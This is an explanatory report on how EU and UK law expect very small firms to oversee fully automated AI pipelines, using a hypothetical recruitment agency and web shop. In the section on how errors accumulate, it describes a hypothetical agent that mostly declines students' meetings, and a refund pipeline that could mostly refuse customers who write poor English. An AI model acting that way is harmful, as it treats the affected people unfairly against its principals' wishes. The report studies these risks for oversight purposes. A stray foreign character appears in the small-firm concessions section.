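# Human oversight duties for small businesses that run fully automated AI pipelines

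## What an unattended AI pipeline is and what overseeing it means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring an AI system and stepping in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act and the data protection laws of the EU and the United Kingdom call for it in various forms when software makes serious decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Much of this law is written for organisations with staff, where an official or a manager can review a case and change the outcome. A very small business often has no one to spare for this. But it can buy pay-per-use AI services and connect them so that a job application or a complaint enters at one end and a decision, a message or a payment leaves at the other. This is an unattended pipeline, a chain of AI and software steps that runs from input to real-world effect without a person looking at individual cases.

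### The parts of a pipeline

The steps in the pipeline connect through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of rules by which one program can request a service from another over the internet. The small business's program sends an AI company's server a request containing an instruction (such as "list the applicant's qualifications"), the material to work on, and a secret key that identifies the account to charge. The server runs the AI model and returns text, usually within seconds. Chaining means that the program puts this text into its next request or uses it to trigger an ordinary software action, such as sending an email. The developer instructs the model to answer in a rigid format, such as a number from 0 to 100 or the single word "reject", so that the next piece of software can process the answer directly. The program doesn't pause for human approval unless someone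 builds in that step.

The developer sets the order of the steps in advance in the simplest pipelines. In an AI agent, the model chooses the next step and the tools to use, and decides when the job is finished.

Up to three businesses are involved in a pipeline. The model provider makes a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it, usually through an API. The system provider develops an AI system for a stated purpose and markets it, or puts it into service, under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. The AI Act sets different duties for providers and deployers, and one small firm can be both.

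A hypothetical recruitment agency has three staff and receives 400 applications a week. Its pipeline has five steps. The first converts each CV from a PDF or photograph into plain text. The second extracts facts such as years of experience and licences held, and the third scores those facts against the job advertisement. The fourth compares the score with a cut-off to decide who passes, and the fifth sends a rejection to everyone below it. The staff meet only the applicants who pass, so they never find out about a nurse or driver who was wrongly rejected. If a careful reading took six minutes per application, reading them all would take 40 hours, a full working week for one of the three. Because the agency built the pipeline itself using a model provider's API, it is both the system provider and the deployer.

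A second invented business is a web shop run by one person. Its pipeline answers customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds through a payment company's API, day and night. The owner bought it ready-made from a software firm, so the firm is the system provider and the shop is only the deployer. A single mistake does less harm than at the agency, where a rejection can deprive somebody of a job, but money leaves the account within seconds.

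### How errors accumulate

Errors compound across the steps of a pipeline. If each of *n* steps is right with probability *p*, and errors in different steps are independent, the whole chain is right with probability *p*^*n*. For the agency's five steps at 98% each, that is 0.98^5 = 0.904, or 90.4%. About 38 of the week's 400 applications therefore contain an error, or close to 2,000 a year, even though a test of any single step would have shown an error rate of only 2%.

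Expected number of faulty cases in 400, if steps fail independently:

| Each step is right | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 57 | 90 | 161 |
| 98% | 24 | 38 | 73 |
| 99% | 12 | 20 | 38 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Doubling the number of steps raises the chance of an error in the chain about as much as doubling each step's error rate. The agency would need each step to be right about 99.8% of the time for the whole chain to be right 99% of the time.

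Real errors are rarely independent. A two-column CV can cause errors in both the reading and extraction steps. If the agency uses one model for both extraction and scoring, it may misread a foreign qualification in both. When errors overlap like this, they affect fewer applications. If each of five steps is wrong in 2% of cases, the number of faulty applications out of 400 can range from 8, if the errors always coincide, to 40, if they never do. The figure of 38, which assumes independent errors, is therefore close to the maximum.

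Because errors cluster, applicants with the same unusual career or the same foreign certificate will keep losing out. Clustering also makes the weekly average a poor guide to any particular week. After months without trouble, a mistyped cut-off or a change in the model behind the API can spoil all 400 cases at once.

Later steps can also change the effect of an earlier mistake. If the scoring step receives the original CV along with the extracted facts, it may recover a fact that the extraction step missed. Some mistakes do not affect the decision, as when the pipeline miscounts the experience of an applicant who lacks a compulsory licence anyway. Other mistakes are hard to detect. If the extraction step drops a nurse's professional registration, the scoring step produces a low score, which is correct for the incomplete record, and the pipeline then writes a polite, fluent rejection letter.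 Nobody could find the mistake without checking the original CV. The formula therefore gives the share of cases with at least one mistake. The share of wrong decisions may be much lower, and the agency can learn it only by comparing outcomes with source documents.

Harm can also build up when no single step is faulty. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages the correspondence of the head of a research group. The agent has a respectable reason for declining each meeting, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Over a week, though, it mostly turns away students, because their requests tend to come at short notice, and the head of the group would never have approved of that pattern. The web shop could easily develop a similar pattern by refusing refunds mostly to customers who write poor English. Each refusal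 would be defensible, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would approve them all.

### Five forms of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce risk. It measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. "Deliberate" means that somebody has the task, the training and a position in the organisation that lets them do it. A shop owner who occasionally happens to glance at the sent emails does not meet that description.

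In per-decision review, often called "human in the loop", no decision takes effect until a person has examined and approved the case. In supervision of a running system, often called "human on the loop", decisions take effect by default while a person watches and can step in to prevent or change them. Writers often treat the two as different degrees of involvement, but Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that they differ in kind. An established scale of automation lists two neighbouring levels, one at which the computer acts if a person approves and one at which it acts unless a person vetoes in time. These look much alike when an attentive person is at the desk, but if nobody is there, the pipeline that needs approval stops while the other carries on.

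Sampling-based review means a person examines a chosen fraction of cases, perhaps 20 of last week's 400, to estimate and limit the overall error rate. In Baum and Laux's scheme this is normally "asynchronous" oversight, which improves later decisions but does not change those already made. The exception is a pipeline that holds its outputs until a person has looked at the batch. The person can still stop a bad output, so the review does not count as asynchronous, despite the delay. An agency with no night staff can do this with little inconvenience by holding overnight rejections until ten in the morning, but a shop that issues refunds instantly cannot stop a mistaken one through later review.

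In review on request, an affected individual challenges a decision and a person reconsiders it. This fits awkwardly into Baum and Laux's scheme because it happens after the decision has taken effect but still corrects that decision. Its weakness is that it depends on the individual suspecting a mistake. In the agency's case, the nurse whose registration went missing receives a courteous letter and has no particular reason to suspect one.

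The remaining form of oversight is limits that a person sets in advance. Baum and colleagues list four things the person in charge of an agent should specify: the purposes it is to pursue, the actions it may and may not take, the values it should weigh in cases no rule covers, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a person. The web shop's owner might cap refunds at £50 and require the pipeline to hold anything above that for her. Holding a case back this way is called escalation, and it amounts to per-decision review of selected cases. On Baum and Laux's account, limits count as oversight only if the person can inspect what happened under them and revise them, so a cap that the owner set once and can never revisit is just part of the pipeline's design.

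Sources disagree about the value of the approval gate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval of each decision as the strongest form of control and the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to approve. It describes watching for exceptions as more efficient but dependent on vigilance, which fades, and reviewing overall results as easy to scale but late to reveal harm to individuals. It recommends combining these forms according to the stakes. Baum and Laux go further and do not count approval as oversight, because the person who approves is part of the process rather than outside it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts their view and holds that a routine approval gate provides no oversight.

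This disagreement is partly about terminology. An agency employee who really read every CV would catch mistakes, whatever the activity was called, but a click on "approve" is not evidence that anyone considered the case.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades on two exam exercises, with 41 student answers each. Many participants went through every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses. They had less than 15 seconds per answer, so the frustration may be due as much to the time limit as to the method, but a three-person agency with 400 applications to check would also have limited time.

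Most of this thinking assumes that several people are available. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight: someone who corrects single outputs in real time, someone who studies the system's overall behaviour, and someone who enforces legal and contractual obligations. In the web shop, the owner fills all three roles. Baum and Laux see a danger in one person both running and overseeing a process. Their first remedy is an independent overseer at another layer, which a one-person firm lacks. Their other remedy is more within its reach: tools that show where the operator's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

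### Four conditions, and an owner who is asleep

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions a person must meet to reduce risk by overseeing a system: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The conditions come from conceptual analysis, not an experiment, and help show where a particular arrangement fails. They can be applied to the web shop, whose owner is asleep at three in the morning while the pipeline reads a complaint and pays out a refund.

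Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button provides it, whereas a broken one is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", something that only seems to give influence. The owner has real causal power because she can withdraw the pipeline's access to the payment account, but she can't use it while she is asleep. Sterz and colleagues also count reversing faulty decisions as a form of influence, so she still has power over this refund if it was issued as store credit that she can cancel at eight in the morning, but not if it was money that a fraudster has already withdrawn. Similarly, the agency can take back a rejection on Monday if the vacancy is still open, but can do little once its client has hired someone else.

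Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. The owner knows nothing at three o'clock, but she may know enough by breakfast if the pipeline keeps a usable log. She can learn little from a line that records a refund of £80 unless she can also see the customer's message and the order. An alarm could alert her sooner, but only to the kinds of trouble that somebody defined beforehand.

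A person has self-control, in the sense used here, if they can decide on any available course of action and carry it through, which a sleeping person cannot do. Sterz and colleagues say that people also lack self-control when severely sleep-deprived, so an alarm that wakes the owner several times a night may not be a good solution. Staying up to watch wouldn't help much either. Sterz and colleagues describe a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders, and watching a stream of routine refunds is unlikely to be much more engaging.

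Of the conditions for effective oversight, fitting intentions are the least affected by the owner being asleep, since she still wants her customers to be treated fairly. The difficulty is that her own interests can conflict with this intention when she is awake. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a manager who must both prevent unfairness in hiring and invite only the best candidates. The shop owner pays every refund herself, so she has more reason to quickly correct a pipeline that refunds too much than one that refunds too little. Months without visible trouble may also lead to what psychologists call "learned carelessness", which is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

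By this standard, nobody is overseeing the refund at three in the morning, but the owner can still oversee the pipeline. In the evening, when she is awake and informed, she can lower the refund cap, and at eight the next morning she can read the log and change the instructions. She can meet all four conditions over weeks rather than minutes. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the pipeline can do in one night and how much of it she can undo. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given setting requires.

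On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an owner who is asleep seems not to be responsible for what the pipeline does overnight. Baum and colleagues look at an earlier moment. They hold that whoever delegates to an agent must answer for what it does, regardless of fault, because that person had the opportunity to take precautions. The two views are compatible if the owner is judged for deciding, while awake, to run the pipeline unattended overnight.

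### How common the practice is

There are no good figures on unattended pipelines in very small firms, and the official figures measure either a broader category or something different. The best series comes from the United Kingdom, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment from March, says that 1% of UK businesses used automated decision-making in 2024, as did 10% of large ones. It also says that only 2% of businesses using AI report no oversight of its outputs. Together, the figures suggest that the practice is rare, though each needs qualifying.

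The 1% comes from a government survey that asked firms handling digitised data whether they used data for automated decision-making. Firms classified themselves, and the ICO notes that many prefer labels such as "decision support". The ICO infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. That may be right, but a label does not show whether the human does anything, and a firm whose reviewer only nominally checks decisions would also have answered no. Such figures vary widely with the definition used. In Bank of England figures that the ICO quotes, 55% of AI applications at UK financial firms involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of those ran fully autonomously.

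The 2% comes from a different source, *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025, so the figure is a year newer than the ICO's text implies. Of the 700 that used AI, 67% reported significant human input or checking, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none, which is about 14 firms. The question covered all AI outputs, and 85% of these firms used AI to process or generate language, so proofreading a blog post counts as significant checking. Only 7% used agents. The study also excluded businesses with fewer than five employees, such as the three-person agency and the one-person shop.

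The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* covered 4,450 businesses, including sole traders, between October 2025 and January 2026. It defined automated decision-making as "tools or systems that make decisions automatically without human involvement". Among firms that used AI, 5% said they had such tools, including 5% of sole traders and 8% of large businesses. Since 41% of firms with digitised data used AI, about 2% of firms with digitised data had such tools, compared with 1% in the 2024 survey. This does not show that the share doubled, because the newer survey put the question only to AI users and worded it differently. The definition also does not distinguish between minor and serious decisions, so a tool that sorts incoming email might count as well as one that rejects job applicants.

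The same survey gives some idea of how many small firms already have parts of an AI pipeline. Among sole traders who use AI, 18% had connected it to their other business systems, which is necessary before it can act on orders or payments. About 4% of sole traders with digitised data, and the same share of firms with up to nine employees, used AI chatbots for customer service. Only 3% of AI-using sole traders had a formal policy on AI, compared with 56% of large businesses.

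Other surveys from 2026 show general use of AI spreading quickly, though their estimates of its level differ. The British Chambers of Commerce found 54% of UK firms using AI, up from 35% in 2025, according to ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption*. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that 21% use AI regularly and 6% have built it into daily work across the business. Those figures seem to come from the May 2026 survey of 1,320 firms with fewer than 250 employees that Enterprise Nation's *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* is based on. None of these figures separates owners who draft emails with a chatbot from owners whose AI agent sends emails they haven't read. For firms of fewer than ten people, the closest measure of unattended use is still the 5% of AI-using sole traders who say that at least one of their tools makes decisions without them.

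## What the EU AI Act asks of a small business

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and has no general exemption for small firms. A business's duties depend on what its AI system is for and whether it built the system or only uses it. The strictest duties, including human oversight, are for high-risk systems and do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

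The Act can also bind a firm outside the EU if people use its system's output inside the EU. It probably covers a British web shop that uses AI to answer customers in Ireland.

### High-risk uses and the exception for narrow tasks

The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A language model fits that definition, but a fixed rule that blocks refunds above £50 infers nothing. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), not every automated decision-making system falls under the Act.

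Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first concerns regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, and rarely matters to an office-based firm. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, from biometrics and education to credit and the courts. The employment entry includes systems intended to analyse and filter job applications and to evaluate candidates, as the three-person recruitment agency's pipeline does.

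Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, marketing and technical documents. The size of the firm makes no difference. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law-firm article, quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on classification. The agency's system therefore stays high-risk even if somebody clicks "approve" on each rejection.

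Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision. To qualify, a system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier human decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. The agency's first step, which turns a PDF into plain text, looks like a narrow procedural task on its own.

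It is doubtful that the agency can claim the exception for a single step. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines address systems that are part of a larger system and whose combined outputs materially influence an individual decision. The agency's five steps fit that description. If developers could claim the exception for each step separately, any of them could avoid the law by splitting a program into pieces.

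The exception does not apply to this pipeline, because an Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate things such as a person's performance at work, so scoring an applicant's experience against a job advertisement counts as profiling.

An agency that wanted the exception would have to give up the scoring and the cut-off. It could keep the steps that convert CVs and extract facts, and have its staff read the extracts and decide. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that such human involvement can help to demonstrate that the AI's task is narrow or preparatory. The agency would still have to document its reasoning before using the system and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the requirement to register.

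### What remains for the web shop

Annex III doesn't list refunds or customer emails, so the web shop's pipeline is probably not high-risk. That could change if the owner also let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, because it would then be assessing creditworthiness, which is on the list. Annex III makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

How the software firm advertises its product also matters. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system presented as suitable for all kinds of work counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. A literal reading could make the shop the deployer of a high-risk system even though the shop uses it only to handle refunds. That would be an odd result, and the software firm can prevent it by describing the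 product only as a customer-service tool for shops.

If the product is not high-risk, the shop has few duties under the Act. The owner must not use AI for a prohibited practice, such as exploiting customers' age or disability to distort their behaviour in a seriously harmful way. Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published guidelines on them two weeks earlier. The main transparency duty here falls on the software firm, which, as the system's provider, must design the system so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The firm must also mark generated text in a way that machines can detect. If the owner had built the pipeline herself, both duties would be hers.

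The owner also has a duty concerning AI literacy, the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. Article 4 originally told providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. The Omnibus reduced this to taking measures that support its development, and added that a firm need not guarantee any particular level for anyone. The preamble gives the burden on smaller enterprises as a reason. The duty also covers outsiders who operate the system on the firm's behalf, such as a freelancer who maintains a shop's pipeline. A short written guide to what the pipeline gets wrong would be a reasonable start. Article 99 sets no fine for breaching the literacy duty, but member states may set penalties for any infringement.

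The Act does not require the shop's owner to review refunds, check a sample of them or keep a way to stop them. If she oversees the pipeline, she does so to protect herself or because another law, such as data protection law, requires it.

### When the builder is the provider

Article 3(3) makes the recruitment agency the system provider, even if the agency sees itself as a customer of the company whose model it uses. This is because putting a system into service under one's own name includes supplying it for one's own use. A firm can therefore be a provider without selling software, and the agency would be one even if it had paid a freelancer to build the pipeline. The agency could argue that an internal tool carries no name, but this argument is weak because it would leave almost every self-built system without a provider, even though the Act expressly mentions own use.

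Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition would apply if the agency had instructed a ready-made general-purpose assistant to reject applicants. Data Protection Report lists creating an agent to sift CVs as one way to become a provider.

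Because the agency built its own system around a model, Article 3(3) applies directly and Article 25(1) isn't needed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a very similar pipeline, which uses another company's models to parse CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. It concludes that the firm that integrates the model into the recruitment system is responsible for compliance. In that pipeline human recruiters make the final decision, whereas the agency's pipeline sends rejections by itself, so the agency's position is no better.

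As a provider, the agency must manage risks over the system's lifetime, examine its data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and test accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also have a quality management system, register the pipeline, monitor it in use and report serious incidents. For recruitment systems, the provider assesses conformity itself. This saves money, but no outside body checks beforehand whether the agency has done enough.

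Punzi and colleagues worked with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the core requirements into a checklist of questions. Even with that support, they found that a firm building on somebody else's model struggles to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance. The agency has no compliance staff, and its access to that information depends on duties that the Act places on its suppliers.

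A firm that buys a finished screening product avoids a provider's duties as long as it leaves the product's purpose and design alone. But Baum and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows whether a deployer who writes detailed rules and limits for an AI agent has "substantially modified" it. If so, a deployer could become a provider by trying to control the system better. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

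### What the person in charge must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

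| Article 14(4) | The overseer must be able to | What this could mean at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that two-column CVs cause misreadings, and seeing when the weekly rejection rate jumps |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Treating a low score as something to check, not as proof that an applicant is weak |
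| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Seeing which extracted facts produced a score, next to the original CV |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Passing an applicant by hand, or withdrawing a rejection |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halting outgoing emails without losing the applications still in the queue |

None of these abilities is technically demanding for a simple pipeline with a fixed order of steps, but a basic version of the agency's pipeline would lack most of them. If it stores only a score and the word "reject", the overseer can't interpret the result, and if it deletes the CV after extraction, she can't correct the result either.

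The agency is also a deployer, so it has the duties set out in Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

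If the agency has reason to think that using the pipeline as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the market surveillance authority without undue delay. A deployer that bought its system must also inform the provider. If a member of staff found that the pipeline had been dropping foreign nursing registrations for a month, that would be a plausible case of discrimination, and correcting the prompt and carrying on would not be enough. The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which at 400 applications a week means records of more than 10,000 cases.

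The Act doesn't require the overseer to be a separate employee. One of the agency's three staff can take on the role alongside other work, and an owner has the authority to do it. The competence and training requirements are harder to meet. The Omnibus softened the general AI literacy duty but left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. The person who oversees a high-risk system must therefore be competent, while the firm need only support other staff in learning about AI.

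### Whether deployers must carry the oversight out

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that these provisions leave a gap. Providers must design for oversight and tell deployers which measures to take, but they see no clear duty for deployers to implement those measures. They consider the duty to follow instructions too general to cover complex oversight mechanisms, and they read the monitoring duty as requiring only passive observation and suspension when a risk appears. That leaves the duty to choose a competent person, which they find surprisingly light given that deployers are closest to what the system does in the world.

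The text of the Act gives deployers less room than this suggests. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the human oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take measures to ensure it follows those instructions. Article 26(3) adds that deployers may organise their own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures, which makes sense only if they have to implement them. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to someone with training and authority, which would achieve almost nothing if that person could be left without any oversight work. Baum and colleagues read the Act similarly: the provider is responsible for design, and the deployer for putting oversight into practice within its organisation.

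Gardhouse and colleagues' argument still applies where the instructions are vague. Article 26 sets no minimum number of cases to check and no maximum time before someone must respond to a fault. If a screening product's manual says only that users should "review results as appropriate", a deployer can comply while doing very little. A manual that requires a person to read every tenth rejection creates a duty that an authority can check. A small firm should therefore read the oversight instructions before buying such a product, because they determine how many staff hours it will require.

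The agency is in a different position because it writes its own instructions. Undemanding instructions would lighten its duties as a deployer, but they would breach its duty as a provider to ensure that people can oversee the system effectively. The gap therefore matters mainly when the provider and the deployer are different firms.

### Whether a person must be present

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) gives the most permissive reading of Article 14, that a human must be able to override the system but doesn't have to be present. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, and the paper is mainly an economic model of penalty clauses in contracts, so the legal argument is brief. It cites the Commission's draft guidelines, under which a system stays in the high-risk category if the person added to it can't overturn the output. But those guidelines concern classification, which human involvement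 doesn't affect even when the person can overturn everything, so they provide little evidence about what Article 14 requires.

The wording of the Act supports the reading better than the guidelines do. Under Article 14(4), the system must enable people to do several things, including reverse an output, which happens after the output exists. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 14(5) generally forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The legislators required human confirmation before each decision only for that use, though they could have required it for recruitment too.

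Other phrases suggest closer supervision. People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, monitor its operation, and disregard its output "in any particular situation". Gardhouse and colleagues read Article 14(4) as assuming that overseers can follow the system's behaviour in real time and halt it or undo its actions, which they doubt is feasible for AI agents. If they are right, an agent running overnight can't meet the Act's requirements.

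Baum and colleagues defend a position between these two. They argue that oversight through limits set in advance can satisfy Article 14(4), because people can understand and monitor the agent by inspecting its record, and can override and stop it by changing its rules and using triggers that stop it or hand cases over. However, the evidence suggests that current agents do not yet properly support such inspection and control. Where effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on them, they think firms should postpone using it.

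On the most convincing reading, the Act requires a named person who can learn of a fault and act before the harm becomes permanent, but does not require anyone to review every recruitment decision or be at the desk whenever the pipeline runs. How quickly that person must react depends on how soon the decision becomes irreversible, so an agency whose clients often hire within a day should have its pipeline hold rejections for a check. A pipeline whose results nobody ever examines would fail on any of these readings, even with a stop button.

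No court has settled the matter, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Bauer warns that an authority can easily see whether a firm appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether that person can catch and overturn a mistake. A small firm could therefore assemble convincing paperwork for oversight that doesn't work. A record of cases in which the overseer changed the outcome would be better evidence.

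### What small firms are spared

The Act's concessions to small firms mostly concern paperwork and penalties. The EU defines a microenterprise as a firm with fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million, so the agency is very likely one.

The agency may submit its technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up, and may run a simpler quality management system. In 2026 the European Union extended the轻 second concession from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized firms, but the agency already qualified as a microenterprise. The Act as adopted in 2024 expressly states that a firm with a simpler quality management system must still meet its other duties, including those in Article 14.

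Small firms also get priority access, normally free, to regulatory sandboxes, where an authority supervises the development and testing of a new system for a limited time. Participants face no fines under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. For a firm without a lawyer, being able to ask the regulator what effective oversight would look like may help more than the simplified forms. But member states have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, four months before the duties for recruitment systems begin.

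The lower cap on fines makes the largest difference in money. Breaking the main duties of providers or deployers can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small firms. If the agency turns over €400,000 a year, its maximum fine is €12,000 rather than €15 million. The cap for supplying misleading information to an authority is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, so the agency's maximum would be €4,000. Member states must also consider a small firm's economic viability when setting penalties. An order to stop using the pipeline could well hurt the agency more than the fine.

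None of the concessions reduces the oversight duties: the requirements for the overseer's five abilities, monitoring, suspension and six months of logs are the same for a business of three people as for one of three thousand. The agency doesn't have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is a study of whom a system might harm, but this is unrelated to its size. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act requires the assessment only in a narrow range of deployments, which excludes most private employers.

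### Dates and missing guidance

The dates after the Omnibus amendments are as follows.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy (in its softer form since 27 July 2026) and the first prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling customers that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026, and new prohibitions on sexual imagery |
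| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The amended Article 111(2) could matter more to the agency than any of these dates. Under it, the Act applies to a high-risk system in service before the Act's start date only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. An agency that starts using its pipeline lawfully in 2027 could therefore run it for years without the duties in Articles 14 and 26. This may end when the provider retires the model that reads and scores every CV, as providers regularly do with old models. Replacing that model could easily count as a significant design change, but the amended Act does not settle whether it would.

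Firms preparing for December 2027 have little official help on oversight. The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 are not binding and cover only classification, leaving the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission extended the consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the subjects the later guidelines must cover and required the Commission to pay particular attention to small firms, but set no deadline for this part.

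Harmonised standards would help more, because the law presumes that a firm following them complies with the requirements they cover. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The agency therefore has no harmonised standard yet for how a person should oversee its pipeline.

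## Laws that apply when no human takes part in a decision

Under the AI Act, the recruitment agency's system is high-risk whether or not somebody approves its rejections. Data protection law in the EU and the UK and new rules in California impose extra duties only when software takes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. Colorado's new law on automated decisions applies whenever the software's output influences the result, even if a person has the last word. The EU and UK data protection rules already apply. The California and Colorado rules start on 1 January 2027, eleven months before the AI Act's duties for recruitment systems.

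### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so the agency's rejections qualify. The web shop's refusal of an £80 refund probably doesn't, although disputes over small sums can reach the Court of Justice. The court's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* began with a refused phone contract worth €10 a month.

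Article 22 is worded as a right, but the Court reads it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

The agency would struggle to rely on these exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to produce a shortlist, but one person could read the agency's 400 in a working week. The contract must also be between the applicant and the firm that controls the data, but a successful applicant normally signs with the agency's client. Consent must be freely given, so the agency would need to offer anyone who declined a real alternative, such as having a person read the CV.

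Even where consent or a contract permits the decision, the applicant can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The firm normally has a month to respond. It must also explain the decision. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment confirmed that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of the logic and results of automated decisions.

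A person's participation takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than a token gesture. The authorities' guidelines require someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

Article 22 of the GDPR has no exemption for small firms. The maximum fine for breaching it is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act sets a lower cap for small firms, but the GDPR does not. Any fine must still be proportionate.

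### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the Court of Justice widened the meaning of "decision" when it held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter a contract. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score. SCHUFA would describe its method to the applicant only in outline, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. If the Court had agreed, the applicant could not have obtained a full explanation from either company, because the bank couldn't explain how the score was calculated.

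Under the judgment, the recruitment agency would probably still be taking the decision if it stopped sending rejections and instead sold its pipeline's scores to client employers who almost never interviewed anyone scoring below 60. The Court set no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

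SCHUFA collected data and sold scores on its own account, whereas the company whose model the agency uses normally processes a CV on the agency's instructions. Under the judgment, the agency is therefore probably the decision-maker.

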